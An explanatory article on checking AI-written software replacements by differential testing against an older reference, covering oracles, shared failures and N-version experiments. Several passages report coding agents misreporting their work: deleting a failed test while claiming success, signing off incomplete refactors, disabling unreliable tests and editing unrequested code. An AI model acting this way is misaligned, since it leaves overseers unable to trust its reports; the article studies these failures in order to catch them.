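# Checking AI-Written Replacements Against a Simpler Trusted System

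## What it means to check a new system against an old one

Differential testing checks software by running two or more programs on the same inputs and examining the inputs on which their outputs differ. It suits a situation that became common in 2026, in which an AI system has produced a faster or more capable replacement for a working program and somebody has to decide whether to trust it. The working program can supply the expected answers, so nobody has to write them by hand.

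The *reference* is the simpler or older system whose behaviour serves as the standard. The *replacement* is the AI-written system meant to take over its job. A *divergence* is an input on which the two systems give outputs that count as different. The *harness* is the code that feeds inputs to both systems, collects the outputs and reports whether they match. Its inputs often come from *fuzzing*, the automatic generation of many inputs, either at random or guided by feedback. Replacements range in size from a whole compiler down to a *kernel*, a small program that performs one numerical operation on a graphics processor (GPU).

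The method matters more now because AI agents write replacements faster than people can read them. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. The AI wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at its peak, and Sumner asked how anyone could review a change that adds over a million lines. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex (2026) argues that rewrites suit AI agents because the existing application acts as a specification, but adds that agents miss the old system's hidden behaviour. Comparing the two systems can reveal this behaviour only if the harness exercises it.

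### The oracle problem

A test has three steps: give the program an input, observe what it does, and decide whether that was right. Machines do the first two easily. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) calls the third step "the ugliest problem in testing".

Whatever makes the decision is the *oracle*, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace to work by William Howden in 1978. They define an oracle as a function that takes a record of inputs and observed responses and returns true (acceptable) or false (not acceptable). The function may be partial: for some records it has no answer at all. They compare every real oracle with an imaginary one, the *ground truth*, which always gives the right verdict and which nobody possesses except in trivial cases. Write D for the real oracle, G for the ground truth and a for the record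 of a test. Two properties then follow:

- D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), so that everything the oracle accepts really is correct.
- D is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), so that the oracle accepts everything that is correct.

In general no practical oracle has both.

Some programs produce output that is easy to check. Anyone can confirm that a sorted list is in order and has kept all its items. Other programs have no such check. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called them "non-testable" because people write them to find answers they don't already have. Examples include a simulation of a new aircraft wing and a compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, when its input is several hundred lines of random code. McKeeman points out that higher-level reasoning is unlikely to help with a random test, so the tester would have to follow the same tedious steps as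 the computer by hand.

Oracles that take less effort to build can catch some errors. A fuzzer can find crashes without a reference because a crash is never the right answer, and by 1990 researchers were doing this by feeding random input to ordinary programs. A regression test checks that a result has not changed since the last run, which is of little use unless the earlier result was correct. A formal specification would be better, but Barr and colleagues observe that specifications go out of date quickly where they exist at all. None of these catches a program that runs to the end and prints a wrong number without any warning, unless somebody has already worked out the right one.

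### From pseudo-oracles to differential testing

In 1981 Davis and Weyuker proposed testing a program against a *pseudo-oracle*, a second version produced independently, perhaps by a different team or in a different language. The tester runs both on the same input and accepts the result if the outputs are equal. The prefix "pseudo" is apt because equal outputs don't guarantee that either program is correct. We can infer correctness from agreement only if the two programs don't make the same mistakes, which is an empirical matter and often doubtful.

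Engineers soon applied the idea to random inputs. *An Effective Test Strategy*, a 1985 report from Xerox PARC, describes generating random test sequences, running them on both a program and a simulation of it, and comparing the behaviour. The harness could repeat any sequence exactly, so the engineer could find a bug by binary search. Building the test bed took much less time than designing and writing the program. The author, an engineer, also judged from impression rather than measurement that the resulting programs were about as free of bugs as formal verification would have made them.

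McKeeman gave the method its name and its classic form, using it on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A generator wrote a random C program, and several compilers, sometimes on different machines, each compiled and ran it. An analyser then sorted the results according to whether the compiler under test had crashed or looped forever, some runs had ended abnormally, or all runs had finished but with different output. If the results matched, the test harness discarded the program and started on the next. If they differed, it automatically shortened the program, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few, before a person looked at it.

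The method is appealing because a computer can generate millions of random programs. Very few of them produce different results on usable compilers, but even a tiny rate yields a steady supply of suspected bugs. McKeeman describes this as using computer time in place of human effort, and compares it to particle physicists sifting through millions of dull events for a few interesting ones. The method suits software whose quality is already under control, since a team with a long backlog of bugs gains nothing from more bug reports. McKeeman reports that developers disliked the technique.

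Differential testing exposed new bugs in C compilers every day that DIGITAL used it. A significant number were in DIGITAL's own compilers, but most were in the comparison compilers that served as the standard. When a new system disagrees with its reference, the error can therefore be in the reference.

McKeeman also foresaw a use of differential testing that applies to AI-written replacements. When a company replaces an old compiler, the new one has to duplicate the old behaviour to avoid upsetting existing users. Differential testing then flags every result that differs from the old compiler's, whether or not the new result is correct. Matching the old behaviour is a different goal from correctness, because a replacement that corrects an old mistake may still be a bad replacement if users depend on that mistake.

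This kind of comparison is now routine. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes its use at Google, where engineers run two versions of a program on the same input because hand-written test cases no longer scale to the codebase. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) applies it to AI output. In one project, a language model translated Zopfli, a 3,000-line Google compression library, from C into Rust. The test harness recorded what happened inside the C program as it ran and turned those records into a separate comparison test for each function, so that a bad translation showed up close to its cause. The finished library was then compared with the original on 1,000,000 inputs.

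### Three senses of "weaker"

It is natural to call the reference the weaker system, but the word covers three different shortcomings, and they have different consequences for testing.

A reference may compute the same thing as the new system but more slowly, which is the easiest case to work with. A slow program can be a better standard than a fast one. Programmers make code faster by adding shortcuts, special cases, stored results, and assumptions about which argument is larger, and each addition is another chance to make a mistake. A slow program can often stay close to the definition of the problem.

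Averaging two whole numbers and rounding down shows this on a small scale. Microsoft's *On finding the average of two unsigned integers without overflow* (2022) collects several routines for 32-bit numbers. One copies both numbers into 64 bits, adds them and halves the sum. This follows the definition of an average directly, and the sum of two 32-bit numbers always fits in 64 bits, so a reader can easily see that the routine is correct. Another computes (a & b) + (a ^ b)/2, which is also correct, but the reader needs a proof to see why. The term a & b keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and a ^ b keeps those that are 1 in exactly one of them. A digit that is 1 in both counts twice towards the sum, so a + b = 2(a & b) + (a ^ b), and halving both sides gives the formula.

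Searching a sorted list is another example, with a larger gap in speed. Binary search looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target and repeats, so it needs about thirty steps for a billion items. A program that looks at every item in turn may need a billion steps, but it has no midpoint calculation that could be wrong.

A slow reference system is usually acceptable during testing because it doesn't have to serve customers. Its speed does limit how many inputs can be tested, since a harness that waits a minute for each reference answer makes only 1,440 comparisons a day. Slowness by itself also doesn't make a program trustworthy, because many programs are slow because they are badly written.

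A reference may instead be *simpler*, handling fewer kinds of input or offering fewer options. It may be an excellent standard within that range, but the tester has nothing to compare against beyond it. Barr and colleagues treat this as a problem of updating an oracle from one version of a program to the next. If the new version only adds features, the old oracle still holds and the tester needs another one for the new features. If the requirements have changed, the old verdict is now wrong on some inputs, so the new rule has to override the old one wherever the new one applies, or the tester will report every intended change as a fault.

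The reference may also be *less capable*, meaning that its answers are valid but not as good as the replacement's. For example, an old route planner may find a longer road from A to B, or an old compression program may produce a bigger file. Equality is the wrong test here because the harness would mark each improvement as a divergence, and a replacement that matched the reference everywhere would be pointless. The reference can still set a minimum standard (no route longer than the old one), but its output can't be used to check whether the new route exists on the map.

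One system can have several of these shortcomings at once. A twenty-year-old scheduling program might be slow, lack half the new options and produce mediocre schedules.

### Five outcomes for one input

For any input that has a correct answer, there are five possible outcomes: the reference and the replacement are both right, only the reference is right, only the replacement is right, both give the same wrong answer, or they give different wrong answers. A pair of averaging routines can produce all five.

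Suppose a machine's integers run from 0 to 255 and then wrap round to 0. The reference computes the average of two numbers as (a + b)/2, rounded down. It fails whenever the sum is 256 or more, because the sum wraps before the division. The same thing happens with 32-bit numbers. In Microsoft's example, the formula gives zero as the average of 2,147,483,648 and itself.

The replacement is a − (a − b)/2, which avoids the large sum. Suppose its author, human or machine, assumed without saying so that a is never smaller than b. If a is smaller, the subtraction wraps. The formula also rounds up instead of down whenever the sum is odd. There are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so we can count how often each outcome occurs.

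| Outcome | a, b | Correct | Reference | Replacement | Divergence? | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6, 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | No | 8,256 |
| Only the replacement wrong | 2, 6 | 4 | 4 | 132 | Yes | 24,640 |
| Only the reference wrong | 200, 100 | 150 | 22 | 150 | Yes | 8,256 |
| Both wrong, differently | 201, 100 | 150 | 22 | 151 | Yes | 16,256 |
| Both wrong, identically | 100, 200 | 150 | 22 | 22 | No | 8,128 |

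The harness compares only the two outputs, so it cannot distinguish the first row from the last. The routines agree on 16,384 pairs, and on almost half of those the shared answer is wrong. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the reference is unsound as an oracle in the last row, because it accepts a wrong answer, and incomplete in the row where only the reference is wrong, because it rejects a right one. Rejecting a right answer produces a *false alarm*, a divergence where the replacement is not at fault, which somebody then has to investigate. Accepting a wrong answer does no harm until the program is in use.

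The comparison exposes this replacement because it is so bad. On 40,896 pairs, about 62% of the total, its answer is wrong and differs from the reference's. Two other replacements show that the number of divergences means little on its own. A perfect averaging routine diverges from the plain formula on 32,640 pairs, and every divergence is a false alarm. A copy of the plain formula never diverges, even though its answers are wrong on those same 32,640 pairs. With a correct reference, such as the routine that does its sums in a wider number, the perfect routine would show no divergences and the copy would diverge on all 32,640 pairs.

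Something close to the faulty copy happened in real software. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug in a binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested for his textbook *Programming Pearls*. The program found its midpoint by adding two positions and halving the sum, as did Bloch's version for Java's standard library. Once a list reaches about a billion items, the sum can overflow and become negative. The bug went unnoticed for two decades in the book and about nine years in the library. Comparing the two programs would not have revealed it, since both contained the same line. The item-by-item search would have given the right answer, but only a tester who tried a list of a billion items would have seen the difference, and such a list was inconceivable in the 1980s.

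Bloch's suggested repair, low + (high − low)/2, is safe for positions in a list, which are never negative. For numbers that may be negative, Microsoft's *Answers to exercise from Scrollbars Part 11* notes that the subtraction can also overflow. The two formulas then overflow on different inputs, because a sum overflows only when both numbers have the same sign and a difference only when the signs are opposite. Comparing their results can therefore reveal an overflow in either one. In the table, where no number is negative, the plain formula and a similar subtraction gave the same wrong answer 8,128 times.

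## Deciding whether the old system can serve as the standard

The plain averaging formula was a poor reference because it was wrong on almost half of its possible inputs. To serve as the standard for a new system, an old one should have a low error rate, do the same job on the same inputs, use few enough resources to run many comparisons, give repeatable results in isolation, and be inaccessible to whoever writes the replacement.

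### Conditions for a usable reference

The two systems have to do the same job because any difference between their jobs will make their outputs differ. Suppose an old payroll program rounds each payment to the nearest dollar and its replacement rounds to the nearest cent. Their results will differ on almost every payslip, and a tax error will be hard to find among the harmless differences.

The old system and its replacement need to accept the same range of inputs. Where the old system has no answer, a carelessly written test harness will count the input as a pass because nothing failed. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, argues that a check on an agent's work has three possible results: evidence that the work is right, evidence that it is wrong, and no evidence because the check didn't run or didn't finish. Most of the set-ups Zafar has seen treat missing evidence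 as a pass.

If a port keeps the old program's structure, its inner parts can also be compared with the original's. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fuzzing for Porting Programs* (2025) describes another AI port of Zopfli, in which the C and Rust versions kept the same interface at every step. The result matched the C version on every input its author tried, but the Rust code still looks like C.

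The evidence for a low error rate should come from use. If a program has handled real requests for years, users have had many chances to notice and report its errors, though only on the inputs they sent. The reference's error rate matters mainly relative to the replacement's. If the reference is wrong on one input in 1,000 and the replacement on one in 100,000, and they rarely fail together, the tester will see about a hundred false alarms for every real fault. A reference with an unknown error rate is worse, because people will argue over which system to believe whenever the two disagree.

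The faster the harness can make comparisons, the rarer the faults it can find in a given time. A fault that affects one input in 100,000 takes 69 days on average to appear at one comparison a minute, but less than two minutes at 1,000 comparisons a second.

The reference should give the same output whenever it gets the same input, and running it should change nothing outside the test. A program that reads the clock or draws random numbers can give different outputs for the same input, and the harness will count the resulting mismatch as an error in the replacement. A billing system used as a reference without isolation might charge real customers a second time.

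When a job's results differ from run to run, the tester can measure how much the reference varies. Zafar describes a study of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which Xinya Du did this. The agent had to repair a planted bug in a script that trains a small language model. Du ran each repaired script for 2,500 iterations and recorded its best validation loss, a measure of the trained model's error on text held back from training. A repair passed if the loss was between 1.361 and 1.511, the range Du had observed for the clean script. Claude Code fixed the bug in all 162 sessions. The range is wide enough, however, that a repair could pass even if it left the script slightly worse than the original.

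If the author of the replacement can edit the reference, or the tests that come from it, agreement between the two systems may mean nothing. Zhang (2026) and a team at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Probably few of these sessions were ports, so the rate is only a rough guide, but at that rate a port that took 300 sessions would include about six cases of severe misrepresentation.

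Du's study also included a setup that guards against this. Agents rewrote operations from PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, as faster GPU kernels. A session scored only if the kernel compiled, matched the original operation's output on freshly generated random inputs, and ran faster than the original. The agent's own account of its work did not affect the score. Given an hour, agents produced a passing kernel in about nine out of ten sessions.

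### The Opus port

Opus is an open standard for compressing speech and music, and the Xiph.Org Foundation publishes the standard implementation in C. In *There's something odd happening in software engineering*, a developer describes using Claude to rewrite it in Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors C allows. (The model was Claude Opus 4.6, which shares the codec's name by coincidence.)

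The developer decided how to check the port before Claude wrote it. The plan was to use unit tests, the official test suite from the internet standards body IETF, fuzzing against the C version, and sample recordings for measuring speed. Claude studied the C code, wrote design documents, and then alternated between porting functions and fuzzing them against the original. The project took 24 days and produced about 63,000 lines of code in 365 commits. It used more than 100 hours of fuzzing and more than 24 hours of mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether the tests detect them.

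The port met the first condition unusually well because its goal was to match the C version's output bit for bit. The Opus standard is less strict because it specifies how a decoder must behave but lets encoders compress in different ways. The developer gave up that freedom, which made the outputs simple to check, since any differing bit was a divergence. The C library had also handled calls in web browsers for over a decade. And a codec is easy to isolate because it turns one stream of bytes into another without needing a network or a clock.

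The C library also took little computing time to run. The project page for *ruopus 0.1.2*, another Rust version of Opus, lists the library as encoding speech at 740 times real time and decoding it at 1,171 times. At those speeds, encoding and decoding a one-second clip takes about 2.2 milliseconds. If the port is equally fast and the harness adds no delay, a single processor core can compare the two on about 80 million such clips in 100 hours.

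The fifth condition was met less fully. Xiph controls the published C code, so the developer could always fetch a clean copy, but the post mentions no lock on the local copy or the harness. The post also gives the hours of fuzzing, but not the number of divergences found or when the last one was found. Those details would be better evidence that few divergences remain.

The finished port decodes 5% faster than the C version on average and encodes 2% slower. It leaves out some niche features, so those can't be compared. A good reference doesn't guarantee a good port. The release notes for *opus-rs 0.1.28*, a third Rust version, list a fix to an encoder that had silently dropped bytes when a packet overflowed. The same release added a test that compares high-bitrate stereo with the C library, which had been available all along.

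A reference can also be hardware. The same developer is building an emulator of the Raspberry Pi Pico, a small circuit board, and Claude checks it against two real boards connected by USB. These checks can show whether the emulator behaves correctly, but they didn't help decide how to divide its work among processor cores. Claude proposed several designs, some slower than the simplest one, and the developer had to work out the design with Claude before the project could continue.

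### Running the old program or reading it

A tester could skip the harness and ask an AI to read the old and new code and report anything missing. This takes less work to set up, but code that reads well can still be wrong. *RefactorAssist and the Refactoring Reliability Gap* (2026) summarises a study by Cordeiro, Noei and Zou that used 10,000 pairs of methods and tests from ten open-source Java projects. The AI models were refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does. Their changes looked plausible, but one in four failed the tests.

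Rank One Labs tested how well agents find an omission by reading. It published the results in *Agent Refactor Reporting*, from assay, its framework for experiments on agents. The idea came from a mistake in Oakridge, the lab's own production codebase, where the completion report on a large refactor listed a migration as finished while old code remained. The researchers took finished refactors of Oakridge code and removed one behavioural check from each. They gave agents the damaged code and a log of the session in which it had supposedly been written and signed off. A hidden test failed until the agent restored the missing check.

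| Code the agents examined | Sessions that restored the check |
|---|---|
| Code moved to new modules, with old and new side by side in the log | 36 of 36 |
| A 693-line rewrite | 2 of 17 |
| A rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule | 11 of 11 |
| A real move that also reshaped the code | 0 of 11 |
| A 2,782-line rewrite | 8 of 74 |

The agents did well when they could match each old line with a new one, but when the rewrite had reorganised the logic, they usually missed the omission and often signed the work off as complete. They did almost as badly on the 693-line rewrite as on one four times as long, and they found every omission in the rewrite that kept a matching rule for each check, so length alone doesn't explain the results. assay suggests that a visible counterpart for each check may explain the better results, but the sessions don't isolate that factor.

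The results also call for caution because all the code came from one codebase and the mix of models varied, from three models on the moved code to twelve on the longest rewrite. The score of 0 of 11 is unfair to the agents because the experiment didn't let them edit the files they needed to change. It is harder to excuse ten of the eleven for still declaring the work complete.

The study also didn't compare reading with differential testing. Its hidden test caught the omissions because the researchers knew what they had removed. A harness feeding random inputs to both programs would have caught an omission only if some input triggered the missing check. One of the three omissions in the longest rewrite involved a new fix, which no agent restored in 23 sessions. Comparing the rewrite with the old program would presumably have missed it too, since the old program never had the fix. The other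 two omissions were of old behaviour, and agents restored them in only 8 of 51 sessions. A single suitable input would have exposed either one, however much the rewrite had rearranged the code.

Reading the code can catch faults that differential testing would miss because they don't affect the output. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that proposes an agent's change only after the change builds and passes its tests. Spotify then added an AI judge that reads the changed lines, because some agents were refactoring code nobody had asked them to touch or disabling unreliable tests. *From prompt rules to failing tests* reports sessions in which agents' code broke the project's design rules but passed every functional test.

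### When the replacement should be better

A replacement that gives better answers breaks the first condition on purpose, so its improvements turn up among the divergences along with its faults.

In Du's training test, a repaired script with a loss of 1.30 would fail because 1.30 is below the range for the clean script, even though a lower loss is normally better. This lower limit makes sense for a repair, because the agent's task was to restore the script, and a surprisingly low loss might mean that the script had begun training on the text reserved for testing. If a replacement were supposed to train better models, the tester would have to remove the lower limit and would lose that warning.

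A tester can still use a weaker old system to check inputs that both systems should handle equally well. If the new version only adds features, the tester can switch them off and expect the old behaviour. If the new version is better at the same job, the tester has to look for easy cases. For example, an old scheduling program may produce mediocre timetables for 200 jobs but try every possible order when there are only five, so no replacement can beat it on five. The tester should choose these cases before seeing any results, to avoid dismissing a mismatch by deciding afterwards that the input was too hard for the old system. Agreement on five jobs is weak evidence about 200, particularly if the replacement uses different code for large problems.

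The tester can also check for properties that every correct output must have. For example, a compressed file must decompress to the original, and the old program can do the decompressing. An earlier AI translation of Zopfli passes this test even though its output differs from the C version's. Similarly, the C version of Opus should be able to decode whatever a new encoder produces.

Most properties rule out only some wrong answers, though a short check is conclusive for a few problems. Greenhill (2026) describes a test, written by an agent, that uses 500 random inputs to check that raising one input to a scoring program never improves the score. An agent could pass this test by writing a program that gives everything the same score, although Greenhill argues that an agent can't cheat it. The property is worth testing, but only alongside others that such a program would fail.

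The minimum standard set by an old system can be a quality score. In Mata Network's *rusty-opus 0.9.0*, a performance-focused version of the Opus audio codec, the output must match a reference byte for byte where the compressed data shouldn't change. Where the data may change, the developers use PEAQ, a standard method of estimating how good audio sounds to listeners.

A single score can hide a trade-off. The encoder in *ruopus 0.1.2* runs 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast as the C library on its default setting, but it skips some processing that the C library does. With both set to the same complexity, their speeds are about equal. An average can also hide a large loss on a few inputs. If a new route planner saves one minute on each of 99 journeys and adds 50 minutes to another, the average journey gets shorter by about half a minute. The tester should count the inputs on which the replacement does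 worse and look at the largest losses.

Even together, these checks can miss a fault. The new planner's routes can follow real roads, match the old planner's on easy journeys and be shorter on hard ones, yet one of them may pass through a gate that is locked at night. If neither the map nor the old planner records the gate, only someone with other information can find the fault.

### An older AI model as the judge

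An older AI model can be a cheap and familiar reference for a newer one, but people's experience with it covers only the tasks they have given it. They can infer little from that experience about harder tasks that only the newer model can do. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the older model can give different answers to the same question. The tester should use one version throughout and ask each question several times.

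A low rate of agreement can be a sign that the newer system is more accurate. Suppose the older model answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, the newer one answers 95% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 77% of the questions. Only the older model will be wrong on 19%, and only the newer one on 4%, so more than four in five disagreements will be false alarms. As with the averaging routines, anyone who chose a replacement by its rate of agreement would prefer an exact copy of the older model to a model that answered every question correctly.

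The older model is more useful on questions where it has already proved reliable, because a disagreement between the two models there probably deserves attention. On harder questions, the tester can check properties such as whether the newer model's code runs or whether its answer stays the same when the question is reworded. The older model can help write and run those checks without knowing the answers. It can also choose between two answers, but its choice reflects only the strengths and mistakes it can detect. If a long argument goes wrong at a step the older model can't check, the model may choose that argument because it is better written.

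The tester can measure this weakness by planting known faults in good answers and counting how many the older model finds, as Rank One Labs did with its missing checks. A judge that found only 8 of 74 would be useless for approving answers. The trial needs to use the same model and instructions as the real judging. In *From prompt rules to failing tests*, an instruction file that worked on a current model failed almost every time on the previous generation, and marking instructions could fail in the same way.

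### Matching the check to the replacement

| Replacement | Role of the old system | What to require | What still needs another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure speed-up | Reference for every input | The same output in less time | Mistakes that both systems make |
| Translation into another language | Reference for the whole program, and for single functions where the interfaces match | The same output, including any quirks that users depend on | Features the port leaves out, and the design of the new code |
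| Feature extension | Reference for the old features only | The old output when the new features are off | The new features and their effects on the old ones |
| More capable model | Reference for questions the older model answers reliably, and a minimum score elsewhere | Correct answers on those questions, the required properties on all of them, and no large losses | Answers the older model can't judge |

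## How often the reference and the replacement fail together

A *shared failure* is an input on which the reference and the replacement are both wrong. Comparing their outputs cannot reveal it if the wrong answers match. If the two systems failed independently and each was wrong on one input in 1,000, both would be wrong on only one in a million, and shared failures would hardly matter. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how often separately written programs fail together, first with programs written by students and more recently with programs written by AI agents. The rates are much higher than independence predicts.

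### The missed share

The figure a tester needs is the *missed share*. Of all the inputs on which the replacement is wrong, it is the fraction on which the reference gives the same wrong answer:

missed share = P(both give the same wrong answer) / P(the replacement is wrong)

The faulty averaging routine described earlier was wrong on 49,024 pairs of numbers. The reference formula gave the same wrong result on 8,128 of those pairs, so the missed share, the fraction of the routine's errors that comparison can't detect, was about 17%. The missed share is 100% when the replacement is an exact copy of a faulty reference. Multiplying the missed share by the replacement's error rate gives the rate of errors that will go undetected however many results are compared.

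A reliable reference limits the share of the replacement's failures that the comparison can miss, because the two systems can't both be wrong more often than the reference is wrong. If the reference fails on one input in 100,000 and the replacement fails on one in 1,000, the comparison can miss at most 1% of the replacement's failures, however similar the two programs are. This limit disappears once the replacement is as reliable as the reference.

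Most experiments record whether two programs failed on the same input, but not whether their wrong answers matched, so the results put an upper limit on the share of failures that comparing the programs' outputs would miss.

### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Some inputs are harder than others, and many programmers' programs tend to fail on the hard ones. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this mathematically in 1985, and *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) describes their model. The model covers all the programs that somebody might write to a given specification, each with some probability of being the one that a team produces. A *version* is one program drawn from that population. The *difficulty* of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on it.

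Averaging the difficulty over the inputs that the program will receive gives the failure rate of a typical version:

p = E[θ]

Now draw two versions separately and run both on the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), and for that one input the draws are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²]. The definition of variance connects this to p:

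Var(θ) = E[(θ − p)²] = E[θ²] − 2pE[θ] + p² = E[θ²] − p²

Therefore:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

On average, two versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, because the variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 1% of inputs each cause 10% of versions to fail, and the other 99% cause no failures. A typical version then fails at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times the 0.000001 expected if they failed independently. When the replacement fails, the input must be one of the hard 1%, on which the reference also fails one time in ten. The comparison may therefore miss up to 10% of the replacement's failures.

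The failure rate of a single version says nothing about which case applies. In each row below it is 0.001.

| How the difficulty is spread | Both fail | Largest possible missed share |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 0.1% of versions | 0.000001 | 0.1% |
| 1% of inputs each defeat 10% of versions | 0.0001 | 10% |
| 0.1% of inputs defeat every version | 0.001 | 100% |

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller allowed for two different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The same steps then give:

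P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so the two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If method A has trouble with 1% of inputs and method B with a different 1%, the two versions never fail together. If half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, the joint failure rate in the example falls from 0.0001 to 0.00005, and the limit on the missed share falls from 10% to 5%.

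This is a good argument for a slow, simple reference. Two binary searches may well both fail on the very long lists that made Bloch's binary search overflow, but those lists are not hard for a program that checks every item in turn.

Negative dependence occurs in practice. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes tests of nuclear reactor shutdown programs written by teams in England, Norway and Finland. Some pairs of faults coincided much less often than they would have by chance. One program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so at least one of the two programs was right each time.

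The same tests showed that programs can fail together even when their programmers make different mistakes. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition changes the result only when all the others are false, because otherwise the alarm sounds anyway. Two programs with unrelated mistakes in different conditions will therefore tend to fail on the same inputs. If a correct program's alarm stays silent on 1% of inputs, the two programs will fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Bishop calls this *error masking* and notes that any calculation that reduces many values to a few can cause it.

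### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known measurement comes from research on *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification and the system uses the majority's answer. The method's promised reliability depended on the programs failing independently. Some advocates also suggested using two versions as pseudo-oracles, with each version's output checked against the other's. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

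Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for part of a simplified anti-missile system. The program read radar points, evaluated fifteen geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and determined whether to launch an interceptor. The students had to work separately but could consult any reference books. They received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

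Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. For each input, a program produced 241 yes-or-no results: the launch decision and 240 intermediate values. They counted a failure if any of the 241 differed from the output of a "gold" program, or if the program crashed. The gold program came from an earlier experiment, where it had run several million test cases. Like other comparisons with a trusted reference, this one could not detect a fault shared by the gold program and all 27 others. Knight and Leveson acknowledged this, but pointed out that such a fault would only strengthen their conclusion.

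Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs each caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, to calculate how many coincidences to expect by chance. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on an input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). A similar calculation gives P₁, the probability that exactly one fails, and 1 − P₀ − P₁ is the probability that two or more do. Over a million inputs this comes to about 126 coincidences, a tenth of the number observed. The difference was 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

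The published table lists how many programs failed on each of the 1,255 inputs, which is enough to work out the average share of failures missed for a pair of programs. The count alone isn't enough, because it treats an input on which eight programs failed the same as one on which two failed. If one program is the replacement and another is the reference, the reference also fails on an average of about 1.8% of the inputs on which the replacement fails. If the programs failed independently, the figure would be about 0.05%.

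The Eckhardt–Lee model describes the average over many possible pairs of programs, but a tester has only one pair, which can be much worse than average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs also failed on all of them. A comparison that used the Irvine program as the reference could have missed all the Virginia program's failures. Using any of the six programs that never failed as the reference would have caught them all.

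Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, meaning mistakes in the program text. About half involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but gives different results in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

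The students came from two universities about 3,000 miles apart, but all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson thought the students had misunderstood the geometry or the computer's arithmetic. They did not blame the specification, which they had revised after the earlier experiment. Bishop suggests that the task also made the programs unusually likely to fail together, because its conditions contain many "any of these points" tests that mask errors. He says it may be a worst case in that respect.

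Van der Meulen later studied many more tasks, using programs from the Online Judge, a website that had collected more than 2.5 million solutions to over 1,500 programming problems. For reliable programs, pairing two versions and stopping if they disagreed cut the rate of undetected failures by a factor of about 100 on average. This means around 1% of failures were missed, close to the figure for the students. Choosing two programs written in different languages (C, C++ or Pascal) helped only a little more.

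### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), criticised the experiment for several years, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that careful development would have prevented most of the common faults. They described the students' work as casual programming and objected that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with different results, in which six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

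Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though that experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and the students had already done their own testing. Knight and Leveson also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict.

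The two sides also disagreed about how much freedom the programmers had. Avizienis called the launch task too small for programs to differ much, since its specification ran to six pages and the UCLA one to 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification was long because it dictated algorithms and intermediate values, which left the programmers less room to differ. The same problem may arise when a tester asks an AI agent for an independent reference, because if the instructions describe the algorithm, the reference and the replacement are both likely to use it.

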